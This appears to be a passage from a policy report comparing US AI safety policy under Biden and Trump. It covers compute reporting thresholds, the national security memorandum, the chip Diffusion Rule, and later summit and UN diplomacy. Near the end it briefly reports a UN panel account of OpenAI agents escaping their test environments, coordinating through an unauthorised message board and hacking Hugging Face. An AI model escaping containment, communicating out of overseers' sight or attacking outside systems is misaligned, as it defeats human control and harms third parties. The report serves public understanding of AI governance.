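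Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical speed of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. Dividing each threshold by this speed shows how long such a cluster would need to reach that threshold. Training runs never achieve a cluster's full theoretical speed, so the last column assumes 40 percent of it. The table includes the EU's threshold for comparison.

| Threshold | Operations | At full speed | At 40 percent |
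|---|---|---|---|
| General models, US order | 10<sup>26</sup> | 11.6 days | 29 days |
| General models, EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | 28 hours | 69 hours |
| Biological models, US order | 10<sup>23</sup> | 17 minutes | 42 minutes |

A developer of a general-purpose model therefore had to report only if it planned a training run equivalent to about a month on a very large computing cluster. By most outside estimates, no company had yet used that much computing power to train a model in October 2023. The requirement was meant for the next generation of models and did not affect universities or small companies.

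Computing power is an input, however, and developers keep learning to get more out of the same amount. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by having its attempts scored. Anthropic could therefore have built several of the world's best models without passing the order's general threshold.

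Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may be important exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to that post, thought the disclosure was consistent with their having used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If so, Biden's threshold would have covered Mythos, whose hacking ability alarmed the Trump administration in 2026, but not several models just below it.

Nesov's guesses also show how quickly a fixed threshold can go out of date. Suppose Anthropic needed 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train Fable 5.0, and newer methods have cut that to a third. A company could now build an equally capable model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, right at the threshold, and after one more improvement it would not have to report the model. Biden had anticipated the problem and told the Commerce Department to update the conditions regularly. Officials could have lowered the threshold, but each cut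 would have brought in more companies, including some whose models were merely inefficient.

The LessWrong post called the disclosure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much computing power the more dangerous capabilities need. This is a better way to put it, because a threshold can miss many capable models and still be useful if it catches the ones that could help with a biological weapon.

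Developers have begun to discuss other measures. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praised loss as a research tool but saw three drawbacks to basing limits on it. One is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit based on loss alone could miss skills that a model acquires later.

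### Instructions for work abroad

Section 11 of the executive order concerns foreign policy, and almost nothing in it is about catastrophic risk. Biden told the State Department to improve allies' understanding of American policies and to lead efforts towards "a strong international framework", partly by encouraging allies to support voluntary commitments like those American companies had made. He told the Commerce Department to plan for worldwide technical standards on subjects such as terminology, privacy and trustworthiness. He also told the State Department and USAID to write a guide to AI in developing countries and a research agenda that covered AI's effects on jobs.

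Two instructions came closer to catastrophic risk. The Department of Homeland Security was to work with allies against AI-related disruption of critical infrastructure, and the State Department was to develop "common regulatory and other accountability principles" for managing AI's risks. But while Biden told diplomats to promote the voluntary part of his policy abroad, he did not tell them to ask other countries for a compulsory reporting duty like his own. The section containing these instructions also did not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

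The order also required a national security memorandum on AI, which Biden signed on 24 October 2024, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. The memorandum was nearly 40 pages long and was by far the fullest account yet of how the government intended to use AI for national security and guard against its dangers.

In the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2024) told the US AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. He also wanted the institute's tests to cover biological and chemical weapons, and assigned the Energy Department to test for nuclear and radiological risks. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop the ability to run rapid classified tests of whether models could detect or worsen offensive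 cyber threats, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024).

Secrecy is useful here. An examiner has to know the right answer to judge whether a model gives sound advice on designing a nuclear weapon, and that answer is classified, so the institute could not have done this work alone.

The target of testing two models was modest, since the institute had already tested one, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The memorandum required testers to try to evaluate models, but a company could still refuse. Its main contribution was involving the agencies that knew most about weapons.

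The memorandum also called for an international strategy. The Center for Data Innovation's *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States* (2024) describes this plan to promote AI safety and democratic values around the world while preventing misuse as the State Department's main task. The deadline was 21 February 2025, according to JD Supra's *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI*. Biden left office a month earlier, so unless his officials finished early, the strategy was left to an administration with very different views. Even if finished on time, it would have come too late to guide the Bletchley, Seoul and UN texts, which the United States had already joined by November 2024.

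Commentators disagreed about the purpose of the memorandum's international work. The R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* described it as building on progress at the UN, Bletchley and Seoul. The Center for Data Innovation emphasised the plans to develop and test AI with allies, and thought the United States needed a larger coalition to stay competitive with China.

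### The Diffusion Rule: safety or competition?

Both motives are plain in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department announced on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. It placed conditions on exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. It would also have imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress wrote to control sensitive exports, so the rule had a firmer legal basis than Biden's reporting duty.

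For advanced chips, the rule sorted countries into groups. Eighteen close allies and partners faced no restrictions, and arms-embargoed countries could expect refusal. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains the limits for everyone else. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence. For larger orders, officials would normally approve licences until the country had received 50,000 chips, and normally refuse them after that. A government could raise its country's cap to 100,000 by signing an arrangement with Washington. A company that met strict security standards could also apply for a separate allowance.

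The rule used the executive order's threshold for models. For many destination countries, a company needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more. Companies based in the United States and allied countries could still run such models in most of the world if they stored the weights securely. The controls also applied to some models trained abroad on chips made with American technology, and to modified versions of them, according to *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the text of the rule in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

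Officials gave safety as a reason for the diffusion rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) warned that wider access to better models would help malicious actors develop chemical or biological weapons and carry out powerful cyberattacks. The rule's security standards were a serious response because they would have made model weights harder to steal.

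Administration officials were just as open about competition. The White House wanted "the world's AI" to run on "American rails" and frontier training to stay in the United States. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan spoke of a responsibility to preserve and extend American leadership in AI.

The rule's design is better evidence of its purpose than the speeches are. A cap of 50,000 chips does little against terrorists, who would be far more likely to misuse someone else's model than to build a data centre. It makes more sense as a way to keep China from obtaining computing power through third countries, and to keep the largest data centres in friendly ones. The treatment of open models, whose weights anyone can download, also suggests this purpose. The rule exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, which was logical because there is little point in guarding something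 weaker than what is already freely available. But it also exempted all open models, so a developer might need a licence to send a dangerous model to one foreign customer but not to publish it for everyone.

Even the chip caps can be defended on safety grounds. If nearly all frontier training took place in the United States and allied countries, later safety laws would be needed in only a few countries. But the rule included no such law, and neither announcement mentioned loss of control. The rule served both safety and competition with China, but the competition explains more of its structure.

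The proposed arrangements with other governments could have changed those governments' policies more than any AI declaration the administration joined, because they offered scarce chips in return. The White House wanted changes in export controls, clean energy and technology security. It did not ask governments to test models or adopt thresholds for severe risk, although eight months earlier it had joined a plan to develop such thresholds.

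### How the rules ended

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, in an order that cancelled many of Biden's at once (item (ggg) in Counsel Stack's copy of the US Code, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months. In a second order a few days later, Trump told his advisers to immediately review every action agencies had taken under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025).

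That instruction was broad enough to cover the national security memorandum, which the revoked order had required. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) lists the memorandum as enacted, while AGORA marks the Diffusion Rule as defunct. The "enacted" label is weak evidence that agencies still follow the memorandum. Its testing tasks are easier to trace, since the Trump administration gave both CAISI (the renamed institute) and the National Security Agency roles in evaluating frontier models.

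The Diffusion Rule survived the first months of Trump's second term, and some lawyers expected it to last. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), written ten days after the inauguration, predicted that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump's officials. On 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it.

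The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave three reasons for the rescission: the rule would have held back innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. It did not dispute the danger from biological weapons or cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn was partly right, because on the same day the bureau warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips and about letting American chips train Chinese models. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) also lists guidance on preventing the diversion of chips. The Trump administration kept the part of the policy aimed at China and dropped the controls on model weights, which had the most to do with safety.

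| Document | Who had to act | Legal basis | International commitment that required it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty, October 2023 | Developers and owners of large clusters | Defense Production Act | None |
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Federal agencies | The president's authority over them | None |
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Exporters of chips and closed models | Export Control Reform Act | None |

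No international commitment prevented Trump from changing the US rules. None of the summit texts required governments to make companies report anything, and the Council of Europe treaty was not in force.

A single specific promise could have made a difference, such as an agreement by each Bletchley government to collect safety test results for every model trained on its territory with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Trump could still have revoked the order, because the promise would not have been legally binding. But he would then have had to find another way to collect the results or openly break a promise to 27 other countries and the EU, and Britain could have asked which he intended to do.

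### Did the diplomacy only export American policy?

The G7 code and the UN resolution both drew on existing American policy, and section 11 formally assigned the State Department to spread that policy. This supports the view that the diplomacy mainly exported domestic policy, and that view is largely right about the content of the texts.

Diplomacy achieved some things that no executive order could have, including access to the British institute's early results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Chinese developer's signature on the Seoul commitments. The companies at Seoul also promised to hold back a model if they could not control its risks, which went beyond anything in Biden's order.

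The domestic rules covered companies that the testing agreements did not. Under the order, any American developer with a large enough model had to report its safety tests. When Trump revoked the order, Google, Meta and xAI had no such duty under it, and they had no announced agreement to let the institute examine their models.

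## Whether 2025 was a sharp reversal

Supporters and critics of President Trump broadly agree that American policy on AI safety reversed in early 2025. Three weeks after the inauguration, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech for having "reset the global dialogue on international AI policy". Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called it a "much-needed paradigm shift" after two summits about safety. Europeans who regretted the change described it in similar terms. According to the German Marshall Fund, the speech and other events of Trump's first year back in office fed a perception of a full-scale American retreat.

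The strongest version of the claim is that the United States went from organising international work on dangerous AI to obstructing it. In 2024 its diplomats wrote the first UN resolution on AI and its officials founded the network of safety institutes. That December, Secretary of State Antony Blinken was due to chair a Security Council meeting on AI, which the United Nations listed as a signature event of the American Council presidency. He told the meeting that hackers could use AI to make cyberattacks more destructive and harder to trace, according to VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*.

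Two months later the United States refused to sign a summit statement that China accepted. In September 2025 Trump's science adviser told the Security Council that his government rejected global governance of AI. In February 2026 only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against appointing the members of a UN scientific panel on AI.

All of this happened. Whether it was a reversal on catastrophic risk depends on what the United States was rejecting each time.

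### What the United States refused in Paris

Vance changed the tone. He said he was there "to talk about AI opportunity" (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Los Angeles Times, 2025, *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*), and said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". Yet the two European laws that CSIS picks out from his speech cover online content and data protection, and neither was written to prevent catastrophes.

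The statement that the United States refused to sign contains almost nothing about catastrophic risk either. The words "catastrophic", "severe", "frontier" and "weapon" do not appear in the copy published by the Canadian Prime Minister's office. The signatories set out six priorities: access to AI, trustworthiness, innovation, work, sustainability and international coordination. They announced a platform for public-interest AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, and welcomed another observatory to study AI's energy use.

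The Paris signatories dealt with safety in one short paragraph, where they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and wrote that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". The Toronto researchers never count the verb "note" as a commitment. The paragraph's only promise about a risk was to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", which mostly means disinformation. The statement contained no commitment on catastrophic risk, so the United States did not reject one by refusing to sign.

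According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, urged countries not to sign the declaration because it found the text vague and unambitious. Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist, told Transformer that the declaration's failure to address catastrophic risks was "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

The American government declined to sign the statement, reportedly because it disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Britain also declined, but complained that the statement was unclear about global governance and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Judging by these explanations, only Britain wanted the statement to say more about dangerous AI.

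The French hosts had moved the Paris summit away from safety before Vance arrived. Transformer called the whole summit "a stark reversal from previous summits" and blamed President Emmanuel Macron most. Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for him, had dismissed existential risks as "science fiction". CSIS thought Vance and Macron agreed on talking less about risks and rights and more about investment.

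The Times report that the new administration insisted on leaving out existential risk complicates this defence of the United States, because it implies that American officials helped remove the substance from a text they rejected. They had little time to do so. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the copy that EU governments received, is dated 7 February, eighteen days after the inauguration and four days before Vance spoke. Its cover note mentions only "a minor update in the title", and Transformer found the final version identical to the draft it had leaked. American pressure may have removed a sentence or two, but it can't explain the summit's focus on investment and adoption, which France had planned.

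By not signing, the United States avoided one promise that turned out to matter. The signatories reaffirmed that they would start the UN scientific panel and global dialogue on AI, which world leaders had agreed to create in the Global Digital Compact.

### How American opposition grew at the United Nations

The United States turned against the UN's work on AI gradually. The table lists what it did on the main occasions.

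| Date | Occasion | The United States |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | First General Assembly resolution on AI | Wrote it |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact, which promised a scientific panel | Joined the consensus |
| December 2024 | Security Council meeting on AI | Made it a signature event of its presidency |
| August 2025 | Resolution setting up the panel and a global dialogue | Let it pass without a vote |
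| September 2025 | Security Council debate on AI | Rejected global governance of AI |
| December 2025 | Resolutions on military AI and on AI in nuclear command | Voted against both |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's 40 members | Demanded a vote and voted no |
| September 2026 | Security Council briefing on frontier AI | Warned against a drift towards global governance |

The August 2025 resolution on the AI panel is hard to reconcile with the view that the change began with Trump's inauguration. The Assembly adopted it by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. At the same meeting, American diplomats demanded a vote on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. They were evidently willing to be the only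 opponents of a measure, but they did not oppose the AI panel in this way.

Four weeks later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, spoke in the Security Council. He rejected global governance and listed "so-called existential risk" with social equity and "climate catastrophism" as ideological fixations that endangered progress, according to the UN's transcript. Earlier in the debate Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, had warned that AI might come to operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control". The Chinese minister who spoke just before Kratsios wanted AI to remain under human control and called for a joint response to its misuse by terrorists. On the dangers governments had discussed at Bletchley, China now sounded closer to the declaration than the United States did.

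In October an American delegate told the UN's disarmament committee that efforts to control AI through global bodies were "counterproductive" (the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025)). By the following February the United States was also objecting to the panel. The Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, and Newsday reported that Russia, China and America's allies all voted in favour. According to the United Nations' summary of the debate, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to stick to its core missions and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

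This objection doesn't fit the panel very well, because the panel only assesses existing research and publishes an annual report. A fairer version would be that governments often use expert reports to justify rules later, so a country that wants no international rules has a reason to stop the process early. Even so, the American government was opposing a source of evidence about AI's risks.

Some of that evidence soon concerned loss of control. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the panel described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The panel vote is therefore better evidence that the United States turned against international work on catastrophic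 risk than the Paris refusal is.

However, Trump's officials were partly returning to an older American position. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the panel to a recommendation by the Secretary-General's advisory group. Biden's officials called the group's proposals premature in April 2024 but accepted the panel five months later. Trump did change the American position, but the United States had supported the panel only briefly before he took office.

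### The case for continuity

The best evidence of continuity is Trump's AI Action Plan, although he contrasted it with the "crazy rules" of a "woke" predecessor when he unveiled it in July 2025. Whitford (2025), in *On AI security risks, US plan shows overlap between Trump, Biden*, found some continuity in the plan, particularly on studying and testing advanced models. The plan assigned CAISI, the renamed safety institute, to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, much the same job Biden had given the institute in his national security memorandum nine months earlier.

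"National security risks" is a much narrower phrase than the "full spectrum" of harms that Vice President Harris had wanted governments to address. It covers AI-aided weapons, major cyberattacks and perhaps loss of control, but not biased software or wrongly refused benefits. The plan therefore dropped more of the trustworthiness agenda than of the work on catastrophic risk.

The rules for the government's own use of AI followed a similar pattern. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's memo with a new one. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI*, found that the new memo kept most of the substance: agencies still had to test high-impact systems, monitor them, keep humans in charge and publish an inventory of what they used. The budget office removed the equity provisions that went beyond existing discrimination law, and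 a requirement to tell people when a high-impact system had affected them. Individuals lost protections as a result, but the removed provisions had no bearing on whether someone could build a biological weapon.

Trump raised biological weapons at the UN on 23 September 2025, the day before Kratsios dismissed existential risk there. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Trump promised that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention, using a new "AI verification system". The convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate to check whether countries comply. Such a system might, for example, search research papers, equipment sales and satellite images for signs of a secret programme, so that human experts know where to look.

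The proposal surprised specialists, because the United States had opposed verification of the convention for more than two decades. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, published on the disarmament website The Trench, found little substance in it, as the title indicates. American diplomats did follow up in the UN's disarmament committee, repeating the initiative to strengthen enforcement and saying that AI would "increase confidence in arms control agreements".

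If governments ever built the system and accepted its findings, this would be a deeper commitment than any in Biden's AI diplomacy, since countries rarely let outsiders judge what goes on in their laboratories. So far it has only been announced, and the Seoul plan for thresholds showed that a stated ambition can achieve little. The proposal also treats AI as the remedy, whereas the Seoul ministers worried that a model might help a terrorist obtain a biological weapon. A system for catching governments that cheat would not prevent that. The proposal makes it hard to argue that Trump's administration had no interest in catastrophic harm, but it reveals little about policy on frontier models.

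### Four kinds of reversal

People arguing about 2025 can be talking about four different things: what American officials said, which international forums the United States supported, what the law required of companies, and what the government did about dangerous models.

Rhetoric changed sharply, including on catastrophic risk. In March 2025 NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, told partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, according to the German Marshall Fund. By September 2026 Trump was calling the existential threat from AI a "hoax". He told the General Assembly that people who had once warned about global warming "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all", according to Roytburg (2026), *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*.

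By then the president disagreed with the heads of leading American AI companies as well as with foreign governments. The day after his speech, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned the Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026). *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's position even with Xi Jinping's.

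Trump's rhetoric was a poor guide to his policy, though. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in the same month that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of Trump and Xi's agenda. By the end of September Trump had agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel with China and signed an accord with six companies on controlling their models. Even in the speech to the General Assembly, he promised to lead the world in AI "safely and responsibly" (the paraphrase in Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026)) and to have the Justice Department watch it closely.

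The rhetoric still matters, because many of Biden's commitments were little more than rhetoric. After Bletchley, officials could treat catastrophic harm as an accepted possibility. When a president calls the danger a hoax, they have to argue again that it is real or describe their work differently. The German Marshall Fund advised Europeans to present joint projects with Washington as work on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity or children's safety. "Catastrophic risk" had become a more acceptable term than "AI safety", which had come to include fairness and representation. The Trump administration disliked those much more than testing models for weapons knowledge.

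The US record on taking part in international AI forums is mixed. In February 2026, the United States voted against the UN panel and stayed out of a declaration on military AI. It also endorsed the declaration of the next AI summit, in New Delhi, alongside China, Britain, Russia and Iran, according to MeriTalk.

The New Delhi text resembles the one the United States had refused in Paris. It is a non-binding agreement based on "inclusive, human-centric AI development", in the words of Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Its seven themes include access to computing, skills and science. On safety, the 86 countries and two international organisations wrote that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI is foundational to building trust". According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), they made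 no concrete commitments and pointed instead to voluntary initiatives.

That sentence lacks the word "safe", which usually came first in the Biden-era formula, though American negotiators may not have caused the omission. More important, the Trump administration was willing to sign general language about trustworthy AI that suited it. It probably refused the Paris statement because of that text's particular wording and politics, rather than because it objected to AI declarations on principle.

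Elsewhere, the United States stayed in the renamed network of safety institutes, kept its signature on the Council of Europe treaty, and never formally withdrew from the Bletchley or Seoul texts. The Trump administration has mostly been hostile to the UN but more tolerant of technical groups and direct deals. At the Security Council's briefing on frontier AI in September 2026, Kratsios accepted that countries might discuss the subject but warned that their dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

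The international texts had placed no legal duties on AI companies, so Trump could remove only domestic ones. He revoked Biden's reporting requirement on his first day, and his Commerce Department dropped the planned controls on model weights four months later. Both were sharp reversals that directly affected catastrophic risk.

The Trump administration then tried to stop states from filling the gap. California and New York had passed laws requiring large frontier developers to be open about their safety practices. In December 2025 Trump signed an order meant to override state laws that conflicted with federal AI policy, and created a task force to challenge them in court. According to the German Marshall Fund, many legal experts expected the order itself to face challenges, because only Congress can override state law in this way.

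In its March 2026 AI plan, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating frontier development, but it did not want Congress to create a new federal regulator. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (2026) points out that five of the plan's seven parts call for new federal action, on matters such as child safety and fraud. It concludes that the plan's approach to frontier development would leave a "governance vacuum" around AI help with biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and uncontrollable models.

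The Biden administration had no such regulator either, but Harris had called on Congress to legislate, while Trump's White House wanted to rule out both state laws and a new federal body. The best argument that 2025 was a sharp reversal therefore rests on domestic law, not on the Paris summit.

The government's own work on frontier risk changed least. CAISI continued testing models and increased the number of companies it had agreements with from two to five. The policy of human control over nuclear weapons stayed in place. The plan for international thresholds lapsed, but Biden's officials had left no draft of them. The clearest losses were the training and assistance under the military AI declaration and the public reports of what the testers found.

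The fact that testing continued is weaker evidence than it may seem that Biden's diplomacy had an effect. No promise to a foreign government obliged Trump to keep testing American models. His officials might have wanted tests after Anthropic's Mythos alarmed them in 2026, even without the Bletchley summit. The Biden administration did leave them an institute with staff, experience and contacts at the companies, and expanding such an institute is easier than building one during an emergency.

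### Promises that had not fallen due

Each of these comparisons compares what Trump did with what Biden promised. It would be fairer to compare it with what Biden or Harris would have done after January 2025, and very few of the Biden administration's promises were due by then.

The threshold proposals were due before the Paris summit, which opened three weeks after Biden left office. His government's international strategy on AI was due eleven days after the summit opened. Most of the other promises, such as the Bletchley one on future cooperation, had no date, so a later administration could not miss a deadline for them.

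Biden's officials had kept some promises quickly. They convened the network of institutes within six months of the Seoul summit and tested two models with Britain before the end of 2024. This is a good reason to expect that testing would have continued and the results would have stayed public. There is much less reason to be confident about thresholds, since no proposal had been published eight months after Seoul. The promises they kept also required the least of companies and other governments.

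A Harris administration would probably have signed the Paris statement, because its mix of access, jobs and trustworthiness was close to Harris's own idea of AI safety. Signing it would have done no more to address biological weapons than Trump's refusal to sign. The administration would probably also have kept the requirement to report safety tests, which would have mattered much more than signing.

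Other countries offer a partial comparison, because they made many of the same promises and did not elect Trump. None of the 27 other parties to the Seoul threshold plan seems to have published a proposal before the deadline either, so it would be unfair to blame that failure on the change of president. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute within days of the Paris summit, four months before the United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name. The UN votes, however, suggest that the change of president did matter. America's allies supported the scientific panel, and Britain and France sponsored the 2025 resolution on military AI that the United States opposed.

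The comparison is imperfect. Other governments may have lost interest in thresholds partly because Washington had, since there is little point in setting a limit for American models without the American government's involvement. Britain, the closest match, also changed governments in July 2024, six weeks after the Seoul summit.
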